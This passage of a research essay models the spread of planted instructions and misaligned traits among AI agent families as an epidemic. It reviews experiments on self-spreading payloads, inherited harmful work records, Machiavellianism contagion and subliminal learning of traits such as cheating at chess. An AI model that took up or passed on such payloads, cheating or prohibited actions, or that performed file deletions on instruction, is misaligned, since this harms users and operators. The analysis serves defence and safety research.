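A large outbreak in the first family involves about 980 agents, and each causes an average of 0.75 × (1 − h) cases in other families. The expected number of crossings is therefore about 735 × (1 − h), and almost any one of them is enough to start a large outbreak in another family. The chance that the outbreak stays in its first family is roughly exp(−730 × (1 − h)).

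At h = 0.99 the outbreak still crosses about seven times on average, and the chance of containment is less than one in 1,000. For an even chance of containment, h must be about 0.999, so that no more than one contact in 1,400 is with another family. For a 95 per cent chance, the limit is about one in 19,000. The limits are looser for smaller families, because they produce fewer cases that could cross. With 100 agents in each family, one outside contact in 140 gives an even chance.

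Outbreaks are even harder to contain when agents can be compromised again, as in the SIS model. The first family would then have about 750 compromised agents at any one time, and they would keep contacting outsiders for as long as the outbreak lasted. Even if only one contact in 1,400 were with an outsider, they would cause a crossing about every two rounds. Separation this strict would only delay the spread, giving someone time to clean up the first family.

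Research on diseases has also found that only extreme separation has much effect. *Epidemic spreading on modular networks* (2019) cites simulations by Sah and colleagues on animal social networks, in which only very strong community structure changed the chance or size of an epidemic. *Effects of Weak Ties on Epidemic Predictability in Community Networks* (2012) found that the average time for an infection to reach a second community rose rapidly only once a measure of separation, with a maximum of 1, reached about 0.9.

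*Epidemic spreading and control strategies in spatial modular network* (2020) models communities on a grid, each with a few links to its four neighbours, and finds two thresholds. Above the lower threshold an outbreak can grow within a community, and above the higher one it can spread across the whole grid. Between the two, outbreaks can be serious but remain local. In the four-family example this intermediate range is tiny because the families are large and the behaviour spreads easily within them.

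### When the other families are resistant

Homophily is more protective if the behaviour can sustain itself in only one family. Suppose agents in family A adopt it with probability 0.4, whoever contacts them, while agents in the other three families adopt it with probability 0.05. Alone, family A would have an R of 4 and each of the others an R of 0.5. The table shows the final size in the SIR model of a large outbreak that starts in A.

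| h | Family A | Each resistant family | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 11% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 2% | 26% |
| 1 | 98% | 0% | 24.5% |

Only strong homophily protects the resistant families, and more of family A is compromised as h rises. At h = 0.1, about 12 per cent of each resistant family is compromised, slightly more than with random partners, because the larger outbreak in A outweighs the small reduction in contact with it. A crossing now leads to only about two cases on average before it dies out, so containment no longer depends on preventing every crossing. The total rises at first and then falls as h increases, much as it can with imperfect vaccines. Jackson and López-Pintado had already suggested that homophily might help an infection to start but reduce its overall level.

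If agents can be compromised again, a susceptible family can keep restarting outbreaks in a resistant one. *Temporal prediction of epidemic patterns in community networks* (2013) simulated two linked communities, only one of which could sustain an infection. In the other, outbreaks died out and started again when a new case arrived from its neighbour. The gaps between outbreaks shortened as the number of links increased. Staff who cleaned up a resistant family would therefore keep finding new cases until someone dealt with the susceptible one.

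### Where the outbreak starts

In the model, the starting point doesn't affect whether a behaviour can take hold, but Jackson and López-Pintado acknowledge that this result is partly an artefact of treating the population as continuous. In a real fleet the first case is one agent, so chance also affects whether the behaviour takes hold.

In the example with one susceptible family, a single case has a 53 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak when partners are random, whichever family it is in. At h = 0.9, the chance is 99 per cent if the first case is in family A, but only 17 per cent if it is in a resistant family. For a first case chosen at random from all 4,000 agents, the chance is 37 per cent. Homophily raises R but makes a large outbreak from one random case less likely, because three quarters of such cases start among agents that rarely pass the behaviour on. An attacker who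 knows which family is susceptible can start the outbreak there, and a planted file that many agents read will probably reach that family anyway.

An individual's position in its group also affects how far an infection spreads. In simulations on badger contact networks, *Social structure contains epidemics and regulates individual roles in disease transmission* found that the size of an epidemic depended on both the first infected animal's direct contacts and its place in the wider network. Chance has more influence in small populations, so a final size of 71 per cent would be a poor forecast for a dozen agents. Wijayatilake and colleagues found that times varied more in small and sparse networks.

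### Agents that join families

A few agents can connect families while barely changing an average such as h. Suppose the four families in the first example are completely separate except for one coordinating agent, which receives one message from each of ten agents per family and sends one message to each of ten agents per family. These 80 messages add 0.2 per cent to the 40,000 contacts that the other agents would make if all were compromised. After a large outbreak in one family, nearly all ten of its senders are compromised. If each message to or from the coordinator succeeds with probability 0.1, the coordinator has about a 64 per cent chance of adopting the behaviour, and the outbreak has about a 62 per cent chance of reaching at least one more family.

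A well-connected agent doesn't always speed up a crossing. *Effects of Weak Ties on Epidemic Predictability in Community Networks* compared three cases, and the epidemic took longest on average to reach the second community in the case involving a hub. This may be because an agent with many neighbours and a limited number of messages uses each link less often.

The type of contact matters as well as the amount. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (Rizi, Michielan and colleagues, 2025) splits the Coleman index into separate values for close-knit groups of different sizes and for the single links that often bridge them. On Pokec, a Slovak social network, the overall index for sex was −0.2, but it was −0.6 for single links and positive in the larger groups. Homophily can raise or lower the point at which a network becomes connected enough for a large outbreak, depending on how it is distributed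 between groups and single links. Two fleets with an h of 0.9 could therefore have quite different crossing times if one mixes families within its project teams and the other mixes them only through the agents that carry work between teams.

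## Does compromised behaviour pass more easily within a family?

Homophily speeds up the outbreak in the four-family example because a contact succeeds 40 per cent of the time within a family and only 10 per cent of the time across families. Researchers have run many experiments on how language models mislead each other, but most test how easily a given model can be misled, or whether an attack developed on one model works on another. These experiments don't establish whether models mislead each other more easily when they belong to the same family.

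### Family advantage or plain susceptibility

Suppose agents in family A mislead each other in 40 per cent of contacts but mislead agents in family B in only 10 per cent. Agents may be easier to mislead within their own family, or B may be harder for any agent to mislead. Measuring how often agents in B mislead each other and agents in A shows which explanation is right.

| Contact | If B is more resistant | If relatives mislead each other more easily |
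|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A to B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B to A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B to B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A single ratio separates the two columns:

M = [q(A→A) × q(B→B)] / [q(A→B) × q(B→A)]

If each q is just the sender's persuasiveness multiplied by the recipient's susceptibility, every factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so everything cancels and M = 1. M is 1 in the middle column and 16 in the right-hand column.

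With two families of equal size, R rises in both columns from 0.25d with random partners to 0.4d when the families are completely separate. The remedies differ, though. If B is more resistant, an operator can discover this by testing each family on its own, and can then repair or replace A. If agents mislead members of their own family more easily, testing each family separately would show that both are equally weak, but not reveal that work passed between them is safer.

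### Messages between agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested self-spreading ideas in two settings. In the first, six agents running on the same model shared a coding project. One of them started with a planted idea and could spread it only by direct message. The researchers counted another agent as compromised if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end. In the second, agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost their context, so the behaviour could persist only in files. The planted text in this setting asked for an action, from creating a harmless file to deleting a user's files.

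| Model | Idea of AI supremacy in a coding team | Requested actions in a chain of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | Mostly failed |

Model family predicts little about susceptibility here. Haiku and Sonnet come from the same developer, but Haiku was about as susceptible to the action payloads as GPT-5.4, while Sonnet was immune. Even the first Sonnet agent, which had the payload in its standing instructions, deleted it and warned its partner. The two Gemini models also differed sharply, although Gemini 3.1 Pro began to succumb when its standing instructions were blank. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that such a harmful idea has to get past a model's safety training, as a jailbreak does.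 Resistance to jailbreaks is similarly uneven across Llama releases.

Attacks also worked on models they weren't developed on. The researchers refined the action payloads against Haiku, the more resistant of their two main test models, and the refined payloads usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote most of the text, though none of the agents in the table ran on Kimi. One model's writing can therefore mislead a model from another family.

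One reason may be that different models associate the same themes with spreading an idea. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked several models to write self-spreading ideas, nearly all returned to subjects such as consciousness and persistence, with Llama 3.3 the notable exception. The researchers then isolated a pattern of internal activity linked to these themes in a Gemma model and a Qwen model. Strengthening it made both models more likely to contact another agent. Shared associations would tend to narrow any gap between q_within and q_cross.

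None of this measures q_cross directly. An attack that works on two models shows that both are susceptible to the attacker's text, but an agent that passes on a behaviour often retells it in its own words. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas drifted as agents retold them, and they expect an ideology to survive less well in a more varied population. Testing that would require putting agents from different families in the same chain.

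### Shared files and inherited work

*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated 36 workflows, in each of which three to twelve people with their own assistants exchanged documents. The researchers developed an attack for each target model on one set of workflows, then tested it unchanged on new workflows with new goals. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of agents, and some chains were eight steps long.

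These results show that compromised behaviour can spread far among assistants that never exchange messages, but they are little evidence on whether it passes more easily within a family. The researchers put much more effort into tuning the attack for some models than for others, so a difference between two models could reflect the tuning. The main experiments also used an outside service to keep the attack intact from one document to the next, so the sending assistant's own style had less chance to affect the spread. An operator can cut the attack off from such a service by blocking access to unapproved ones.

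Wu and colleagues came closer to a cross-family test with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated workplace tasks. In each task, a recipient agent took over a record of unfinished work, written by a Qwen model modified to weaken its refusals, in which the previous agent was about to do something prohibited. For comparison, they gave each recipient an ordinary version of the task and a direct request to do the harmful thing. They counted harm only if a protected log showed that the recipient itself had carried out the prohibited action.

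| Recipient | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Among the models that inherited work from Qwen, Qwen itself did the most harm, as a family advantage would predict. However, the Qwen recipient ran on the same service that had produced the records. Its susceptibility can also account for almost the whole pattern, because it complied with 90 per cent of direct requests even without the inherited work. Inheriting the work added only 5 percentage points for Qwen, compared with 30 to 45 points for the others, although a model that starts at 90 per cent has little room to rise.

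The other rows are more informative. In them, a record written by one family led models from two others to do harm in 40 to 85 per cent of cases. A service labelled GPT-5.5, which received the records in a slightly different format, did harm in 10 of 19 cases after inheriting work and in 4 of 19 after a direct request. q_cross can be high when the compromised behaviour arrives as work in progress, whatever the value of q_within.

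The study cannot show whether GLM would be misled more often by GLM's records, because every record came from Qwen. Each recipient attempted each scenario once, so a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 points. The researchers also recorded harm without testing whether the recipient would pass the behaviour on, which is needed to estimate q. Recipients that did no harm had not always resisted. When the researchers cut the records short, DeepSeek did no harm in 60 attempts, but it timed out in 22 of them and left the other 38 unresolved.

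### Preferences and traits

Agents may also influence each other gradually. Liu's matrix of influence measures how much an agent's preference among reasoning strategies shifts in response to another agent's verdicts on its answers. After 20 rounds, the shifts averaged 0.20 among three agents running on DeepSeek (range 0.14 to 0.30) and 0.15 in a group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude (range 0.12 to 0.19).

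The gap suggests stronger influence within a family, but it may be noise. Liu replaced the judges with coin flips in two control runs and still measured average shifts of 0.13 and 0.17. The difference between those runs is almost as large as the gap between the same-model and mixed groups. Liu also cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o shifted DeepSeek by 0.85 to 1.3, far more than DeepSeek agents shifted each other.

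Liu claims that preferences built into the models matter more than the instructions they receive, citing a rise in the mixed group's average shift to 0.25 when all three judges had the same neutral instructions. This result comes from a single run with models from three different families. If built-in preferences caused the rise, the three families must have shared some of them, which would weaken the case for a family advantage.

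Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested whether agents' answers to personality questions changed after they played games in which they could cooperate with two other players or exploit them. In some games all three players had neutral instructions, and in others one opponent was told to win by any means. The table gives the change in the neutral player's score for Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1.

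| Model | All players neutral | One malicious and one benevolent opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The change of company moved Llama's score by 0.30 and Qwen's by 0.01. Recipients therefore differ greatly in how much company affects them, and that difference alone is enough for homophily to raise R. Chang and colleagues report results for each model but not for each pairing of models, so the experiment can't show whether Llama is more easily influenced by another Llama than by a different model. The scores are also based on what agents said about themselves after a game, which may not match how they would treat the next agent they meet.

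Agents may send each other signals that a reader can't see. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which carefully chosen words in harmless conversations biased agents' preferences for animals. A family advantage is most plausible here, because a signal with no readable meaning has to rely on something the two models share. The clearest evidence of this reliance comes from training.

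### What a short warning does

A brief warning can matter more than any difference between families. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph describing self-spreading ideas to the recipients' standing instructions. Transmission fell almost to zero and stayed there even when the researchers tried to develop new payloads to overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded their compromised partners to remove the payload.

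A warning reduces every entry in the warned family's row of the next-generation matrix, because that family resists every sender. If every family has the warning and q falls to 0.02 or less, an agent with ten contacts compromises at most 0.2 others on average, regardless of h. If an operator warns only one family, the others are more susceptible than the warned family, which is one of the conditions under which homophily raises R.

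The wording of a reminder evidently matters more than its frequency. When Chang and colleagues repeated an agent's existing instructions before every turn, the rise in Machiavellianism grew to 0.38 for DeepSeek and 0.45 for Llama. Those instructions described the agent as a competitive game player and contained nothing about manipulation. When the researchers added statements of cooperative values that the model had endorsed before the game, the change fell to −0.02 for DeepSeek and 0.04 for Llama.

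The warning may also protect less well against ordinary falsehoods. The payloads in the experiment contained explicit requests for agents to pass them on, which is the behaviour the warning described. A claim that a supplier needs no second approval doesn't look like a self-spreading idea, so the payments agent at the accounting firm might accept it despite the warning.

Other details of the set-up also affected adoption. Agents trusted messages less when told that they came from a social network, and agents with tasks to do often forgot to pass the behaviour on. Adoption also depended on whether agents could edit their own standing instructions. A compromised agent whose instructions contained the payload compromised its next partner in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent when the payload was in another file. If one family's framework allows such edits and another's does not,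 the difference could easily be mistaken for a family effect.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Compromised behaviour can also spread when one model trains on another's outputs. This is much slower than spread through messaging, because each transmission needs a training run. It is also harder to reverse, because the change is in the weights and survives a reset. Every agent that runs on the new model has the behaviour from the start.

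In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from training data that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. On any training example, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

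Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This is positive unless Δ has no effect on the outputs. Each step therefore moves the student somewhat toward the teacher, even if the example is a list of numbers. A student that began with different weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument applies to small changes and does not establish how strongly the student will eventually show the trait.

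In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated a clear demonstration of the effect by Cloud and colleagues. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. They then trained a second network with the same starting weights on images of random noise, teaching it only to match three of the first network's outputs that were unrelated to digit labels. The second network learned to classify digits without training on any images of them.

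### Qwen and Llama students

Feng and colleagues also made the most direct comparison between families. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write a million number sequences. They then trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same sequences. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 per cent of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

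This is one column of the table at the start of the section, with Qwen as the only sender. Alone, it does not rule out that Llama is simply slow to learn from such data, but other evidence makes that less likely. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained the same Llama model on the outputs of a Llama teacher that gave harmful answers to certain kinds of question. They filtered out the harmful answers first, yet the student gave harmful answers to 57.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 6.7 per cent before training and 83.3 per cent for the teacher. Llama can evidently pick up a hidden trait from another Llama model. The two experiments used different traits and data, so they cannot be combined into a value of M.

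Results from passing numbers between unrelated models mostly match those of Feng and colleagues. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, but a later study reported some transfer between Gemma and Qwen. A shared base model therefore gives a large but not absolute advantage for transfer through numbers.

Subliminal learning can transmit more serious traits than a preference for cats. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. After training on the teacher's number sequences, students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5 per cent of such questions, but never for questions with a man's name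 or no name. In both experiments, the student shared the teacher's base model and learned from the teacher's word probabilities as well as the words it chose.

Access to those probabilities often strengthens transfer. In Askin and colleagues' experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 57.6 to 71.5 per cent when the student learned from the Llama teacher's full probabilities. The share was 67.2 per cent when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored it, so filtering the teacher's writing would not have prevented the transfer. The subject of the data made a bigger difference. When mathematics problems replaced general questions, all three figures were between 24 and 32 per cent.

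### Natural language crosses families more easily

A shared base model gives less of an advantage when the training data are ordinary prose. In the phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as for Catholicism, answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to reveal it. Feng and colleagues report that students from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who found that influence passed to a different model more readily through natural language than through numbers.

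The likely reason is that the prose still contained clues. Feng and colleagues found that about one answer in 200 in the Catholicism data used a word such as "grace" or "reverence", which suggests the religion without naming it. When they repeated the filtering with a different model as judge, the new judge rejected about half of a sample of these answers but only 2 per cent of the rest. In one of the settings tested, students trained on the newly filtered data named Catholicism about half as often. Any capable model can pick up the meaning of a word, whatever its family, but a pattern hidden in a list of numbers depends more on how one particular base model works.

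Agents at work mostly exchange readable text. The false exemption at the accounting firm worked because the payments agent understood it, and an agent from another family would have understood it just as well. The large gap between Qwen and Llama students is therefore a poor guide to what happens when agents exchange messages. It is more relevant when a developer trains its next model on the logs of its current one.

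### Is the effect an artefact of one training method?

Nief and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a number called its rank. The researchers found no transfer when they trained all the weights. When they used LoRA, transfer first rose and then fell as the rank increased.

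Feng and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to using one learning rate for every rank. When they chose the best rate for each rank, the smallest LoRA add-ons transferred the trait most strongly, and transfer declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat in 87 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 examples, full training also transferred the trait strongly. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, but LoRA greatly reduces the data needed.

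The objection is still a reason to treat the measured amounts of transfer with caution. Feng and colleagues selected the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which the student best predicted unseen number sequences, as a developer might, the student still picked up the preferences for cats and dolphins but hardly picked up those for owls and dogs. An adoption probability for this channel means little unless it is reported with the training method and the amount of data.

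### Which entries of the matrix are known

These experiments fix the number of contacts by design, so at best they provide the values of q that go into the next-generation matrix.

| Source | Sender | Recipients | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Several models, one at a time | Same model as the sender | Adoption and onward spread within a model |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | GPT-5.6 Luna, in the larger simulations | GPT-5.6 Luna | Spread after an attack tuned to the model |
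| Wu and colleagues | Modified Qwen | Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT-5.5 | Harmful actions, without onward spread |
| Liu | DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Claude | All cross-model pairs, but only DeepSeek with itself | Shifts in preference that may be noise |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen | Qwen, Llama | Transfer through training |
| Askin and colleagues; Dubiński and colleagues | Several models | Students with the sender's base model | Transfer through training |

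No row contains all four values needed for M. Liu comes nearest because it measures influence between different models in both directions, but it pairs only DeepSeek with itself. For messages and files, the evidence shows large differences in susceptibility and substantial spread across families, but the size of any family advantage is unknown. For training on data without readable clues, there is good evidence that behaviour passes much more easily to students that share the teacher's base model, though researchers have mostly tested this in one direction at a time.

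The effect of h on R depends heavily on the gap between adoption probabilities within and across families. If these probabilities had the same ratio as Liu's averages, 0.20 to 0.15, in a population of four equal families, raising h from 0 to 0.5 would increase R by about 12 per cent. With a ratio like that between the Qwen and Llama students, say 60 to 3, the same change would more than double R.

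A fairly small experiment could test this directly for messages. Two models of similar ability from different families would each try to pass a harmless false claim to a copy of themselves and to the other model, with the same framework and instructions throughout. If the true rates were 30 per cent within families and 20 per cent across them, about 150 independent trials for each of the four pairings would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 40 and 10 per cent, a few dozen would be enough. The sending agent should write its own messages, since a fixed text would remove any advantage from its style, and the test should run for at least one more step to check whether the recipient passes the claim on.

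## Where the comparison with vaccination holds and where it fails

Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, because an infection dies out if it keeps reaching people who are immune. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) describes this indirect protection as herd immunity. Like-with-like mixing weakens it, because unvaccinated people who mostly meet each other have fewer immune contacts.

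A model family that resists a planted instruction seems closely comparable to a group of vaccinated people. The comparison is exact when a patch protects one whole family against one attack. It is less reliable when protection varies within a family or when the attack changes as it spreads.

### How much protection a population needs

Let R0 be the reproduction number when nobody has protection. If a share v of people have a perfect vaccine and people meet at random, a share v of contacts are with vaccinated people and cause no cases, so R = R0(1 − v). Outbreaks die out once v is greater than 1 − 1/R0.

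Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, extended this result to people who prefer contacts with the same vaccination status. They used an SIR model on a random network in which vaccinated and unvaccinated people have equally many contacts on average. Here h is the Coleman index for vaccination status. An unvaccinated person has a share 1 − v(1 − h) of contacts with other unvaccinated people, and with a perfect vaccine only those contacts can spread the disease:

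R = R0 × [1 − v(1 − h)]

Setting R to 1 gives the coverage needed for herd immunity:

v = (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − h)

| R0 | h = 0 | h = 0.3 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 48% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | Everyone |
| 3 | 67% | 95% | Everyone |
| 21 | 95% | Everyone | Everyone |

Once h reaches 1/R0, herd immunity requires vaccinating everyone. However small the unvaccinated group is, each case in it causes at least R0 × h more cases within the group, as long as there are people left to infect. For R0 = 1.5, Hiraoka and colleagues found that strong homophily could let a disease infect up to 58 per cent of unvaccinated people, even when coverage was well above the 33 per cent that is enough under random mixing.

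The last row matches the R that *AgentWorm* gives for its most resistant model. At that value, an h of about 0.05 is enough to prevent herd immunity. Faster clean-up lowers R0, so a population can tolerate more homophily.

People tend to mix with others of the same vaccination status. *Vaccination homophily in ego contact networks during the COVID-19 pandemic* used contact diaries from Hungary and found strong clustering among both vaccinated and unvaccinated people, especially in families and other close relationships. In *Effect of homophily and correlation of beliefs on COVID-19*, Kadelka and McCombs (2021) found substantially worse outcomes in a modelled society where vaccination, cautious behaviour and personal risk were correlated. A fleet of agents could have the same problem if the teams that skip security patches also skip monitoring, because their agents would be easier to compromise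 and would stay compromised for longer.

### Protection that sometimes fails

No vaccine works for everyone. Wang, Bauch and colleagues cite failure rates of 2 to 50 per cent for licensed vaccines, even in clinical trials. In the model used by Hiraoka and colleagues, a vaccine can reduce a person's chance of catching the disease, their chance of passing it on, or both. The herd immunity threshold depends on ε, the fraction of the first chance that remains after vaccination multiplied by the fraction of the second that remains. If a vaccine halves both chances, ε is 0.25. Herd immunity is impossible when ε is greater than 1/R0, even if everyone has the vaccine.

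An agent can be protected against acting on an instruction but still spread it. For example, it might refuse to skip an invoice's approval but still copy the false claim that the invoice is exempt into a report. A test that counts only harmful actions would class this agent as protected, even though it can still pass the claim to others.

With an imperfect vaccine, more homophily doesn't always mean a larger epidemic. Hiraoka and colleagues give an example with R0 = 3, where 80 per cent of people have a vaccine that prevents infection in 75 per cent of recipients. The epidemic reaches between 13 and 24 per cent of the population, with its peak near h = 0.62. Solving their equations at three levels of homophily shows who is infected:

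| h | Unvaccinated people infected | Vaccinated people infected | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8% | 13% |
| 0.62 | 84% | 9% | 24% |
| 1 | 94% | 0% | 19% |

A larger outbreak in the vulnerable group can infect more of the other group even when the two have less contact, as in the earlier fleet with one susceptible family. Complete separation ends infections among vaccinated people, because their reproduction number is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is below 1.

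Burgio, Steinegger and Arenas (2021), in *Homophily impacts the success of vaccine roll-outs*, reached similar conclusions with a different SIR model. When coverage and efficacy were high relative to R0, mixing between vaccinated and unvaccinated people reduced total infections. When they were low, mixing increased infections, because vaccinated people needed each other's protection. In between, infections were highest at an intermediate level of mixing.

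Burgio and colleagues then tested the model on four weeks of Bluetooth contact data from 672 people in the Copenhagen Networks Study. The data contained about 375,000 interactions, sorted into five-minute intervals. They gave half the people a simulated vaccine and swapped vaccination status between neighbours until the network had the homophily they wanted. They kept the average number of contacts equal for vaccinated and unvaccinated people, since a difference in contacts could otherwise have produced the result.

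With R0 = 6, random mixing helped when the vaccine was effective enough, but the benefit disappeared as efficacy fell, and at low efficacy random mixing was slightly harmful. The network's structure didn't allow very strong homophily, so the simulations probably understate how much separation can help when a vaccine is weak.

The effect also depends on the measure of harm. With 70 per cent coverage, 80 per cent efficacy and R0 = 5, more mixing in the model lowered the peak number of simultaneous infections but raised the total number of people infected. An operator with limited staff for incident response might accept the larger total to get the lower peak.

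### One patched family

The vaccination model applies directly to agents when one family has a patch against a particular attack and the others don't. The patch might be a change to the model or a warning in the agents' standing instructions. If the patch protects every agent that has it, family and protection status are the same thing, so the two values of h are equal.

If the patched family has 60 per cent of the agents and R0 is 2, random mixing gives R = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and herd immunity protects the unpatched agents. This protection fails once h exceeds 1/6. At h = 0.3, an unpatched agent has 58 per cent of its contacts with other unpatched agents, so R = 1.16 and the attack can spread. In the SIR model, a large outbreak then compromises about 26 per cent of the unpatched agents.

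If the operator counts only patched agents, the fleet looks equally safe at both levels of homophily. So to rely on herd immunity, the operator also needs to know how often unpatched agents contact each other.

### Family is not immune status

Most families contain a mixture of protected and unprotected agents. Two copies of a model may have different instructions, tools or software versions, and only one may have the warning. In the *Cowpox* (2025) experiments, every agent queries the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but agents differ in whether the images in their memory include a harmful sample or a cure that other agents have passed on. Because immunity depends on what is in memory, it can differ between agents with identical weights.

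A measured preference for one's own family then overstates mixing by status. Let v(a) be the protected share of family a, v̄ the protected share of the whole population, and h the homophily by family. If agents ignore protection status when they choose partners inside a family, a protected agent in family a meets protected agents in a share

h × v(a) + (1 − h) × v̄

of its contacts. Averaging this over all protected agents gives v̄ + h × Var(v)/v̄, where the variance is between families and weighted by their size. The Coleman index for status is the excess over v̄, divided by 1 − v̄:

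h(status) = h × Var(v) / [v̄(1 − v̄)]

The fraction on the right is 1 when each family is either entirely protected or entirely unprotected, as in the patched-family example. It is 0 when every family has the same protected share. In that case, even complete separation by family produces no homophily by status.

Suppose two equally large families are 90 and 30 per cent protected. The average is 0.6, so the total variance in protection status is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance between families is 0.09, which is 0.375 of the total. A strong family preference of h = 0.8 therefore gives a status homophily of 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. If the families were 65 and 55 per cent protected, the same preference would give a status homophily of less than 0.01.

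Burgio and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to estimate how people mixed by vaccination status in several countries and regions in 2021. They combined data on contacts between age groups with each group's vaccine coverage, and assumed that people ignored vaccination status within their age group. The estimates showed like-with-like mixing for almost the whole period, but the researchers treat them only as a qualitative indication, because wealth and location also influence who meets whom. Differences between companies could similarly produce status homophily among agents that an analysis by family would miss.

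Even the correct status homophily doesn't fully determine R. For the families with 90 and 30 per cent protection and R0 = 2, R is 0.80 with random partners. At h = 0.8, the vaccination formula gives 1.16 using the status homophily of 0.3, but the next-generation matrix, which keeps the families separate, gives 1.26. Unprotected agents in the weaker family have 64 per cent of their contacts with other unprotected agents, compared with 16 per cent in the stronger family. The vaccination formula gives a lower R because it averages these figures, although the outbreak grows mainly in the weaker family.

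How homophily is split between close-knit groups and single links also matters here. In one of Rizi and colleagues' vaccination scenarios, the critical value at which large outbreaks begin ranged from 0.5 to 0.64, even though overall homophily stayed at 0.5.

These problems limit the use of family as a substitute for status, but in the example homophily still raises R from below 1 to above it. Operators can measure status more directly than epidemiologists usually can. *The role of vaccine status homophily in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Are, Card and Colijn, 2024) had to rely on what residents of British Columbia said they believed about their contacts' vaccination. A company can check its configuration records to see which agents have a given patch, and its message logs to see which agents contact each other.

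### A different attack, a different vulnerable family

A model that resists one idea may still adopt another. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' coding teams, DeepSeek V3.2 took up the idea of AI supremacy and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. But Haiku recorded the idea of AI welfare in its memory file, as did every other model tested except DeepSeek, apparently because DeepSeek was less capable rather than more cautious. Haiku also readily adopted a devotion to whales, and its agents began planning software to translate whale calls.

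Which model is more vulnerable can also depend on the form of the attack. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm more often than GLM-5.3-Flash when given complete records of harmful work. With shortened records, DeepSeek stalled and did no harm, while GLM did harm in six of 60 attempts. All six came from the 22 records in which the cut left a complete tool call (a fully specified action, such as a command to release a file).

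A family can be well protected against one attack and vulnerable to another. Suppose family A is 90 per cent protected against attack X and family B is 30 per cent protected, while the figures are reversed for attack Y. A company that separates the families to shield A from X also leaves A's agents mostly in contact with each other, which helps Y spread. If both families are 60 per cent protected against attack Z, separating them has no effect on whether Z can spread.

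Vaccination has the same limitation in principle, since a measles vaccine doesn't prevent influenza. Epidemiologists therefore calculate coverage and homophily separately for each disease, and security teams could do the same for each type of attack. However, a measles vaccine seldom makes a person more vulnerable to influenza, whereas the traits that protect an agent from one attack can expose it to another. Haiku's willingness to discuss animal welfare or the moral status of AI probably makes it a better conversational partner, but it also made Haiku easier to influence through those ideas. Attackers can test several families in advance and choose an attack that suits the weakest, so a general security score for each family could be falsely reassuring.

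### Transmission that depends on the pair

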